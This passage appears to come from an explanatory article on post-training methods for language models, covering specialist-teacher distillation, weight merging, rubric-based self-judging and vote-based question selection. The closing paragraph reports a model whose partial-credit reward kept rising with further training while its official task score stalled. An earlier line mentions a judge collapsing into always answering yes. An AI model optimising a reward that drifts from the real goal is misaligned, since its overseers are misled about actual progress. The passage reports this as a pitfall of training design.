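- The vision specialists train mostly on answers that a program can check.

The student starts from the same checkpoint as its teachers and learns from them in two rounds. NVIDIA split the training because some skills improved within a few steps and then declined while others were still improving. The first round lasts 30 steps and gives the agent and reasoning teachers 60% of the prompts. The second lasts 40 steps and concentrates on chat and vision. In this round, prompts from the agent and reasoning domains go to a frozen copy of the student from the end of the first round, to protect what the student has already learned.

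The second round also replaces each teacher with a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student. The mistaken 1 would then get an advantage of −0.20 instead of −2.30, and no token's advantage can fall below −0.22. This prevents a few tokens to which a teacher assigns very low probability from dominating an update.

Distillation still needs someone to decide which teacher scores which prompt. A request to explain to a ten-year-old why 1 is not a prime needs both correct mathematics and a friendly tone, but in NVIDIA's system only one specialist would score it. The pipeline must also train and run every teacher, although the student needs only one rollout per prompt because distillation doesn't compare rollouts within a group.

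### Is merging better than mixing?

*DeepSeek-V4* states that distillation avoids the loss of ability often seen when developers mix rewards or average the specialists' weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, reports more favourably on merging weights. Its largest model has five specialists: search, office work, tool use, science, and following instructions while declining questions it can't answer. Merging their weights took a few minutes and kept most of each specialist's gains. Supervised training then filled the gaps.

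A simpler kind of merging did worse in *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026). Adding a mathematics specialist's weight changes to those of a coding specialist produced a 7-billion-parameter model that scored below the mathematics specialist on AIME 2025. These reports use different models and merging methods, so they don't establish which approach is best.

Training on one subject can help with another. For K2-Horizon's 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models, the coding specialist did better when it started from a checkpoint already trained on mathematics. This agrees with Yin and colleagues' finding that skill in one subject carries over to the other. Training the smallest model, with 0.9 billion parameters, on mathematics alone made its outputs lose too much variety, so the developers alternated between mathematics and code.

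### What the combinations do to human labels

Combining rewards reduces the need for human judgement but doesn't remove it. *DeepSeek-V4* drops the usual reward model for tasks that are hard to check. Instead, the policy judges responses against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to answer. The developers say this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. An untrained judge would risk the always-yes collapse that Dash and colleagues saw.

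These pipelines can also use agreement among samples to select training questions, rather than as a reward. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA generated questions about company filings and decided which were answerable partly by taking votes among several attempts at answering them. A wrong vote at this stage adds a bad question to the training set or leaves out a good one, whereas a wrong vote used as a reward directly trains the policy towards the wrong answer.

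When a combined pipeline gives partial credit, the reward can also keep rising without further progress toward the goal. After NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3.5 Bolt on simulated tools, the model's score on a public test of tool use rose from 48 to 56. With further training, the model completed a larger share of each task, but its official score stopped improving because that score counts only tasks completed above a threshold.
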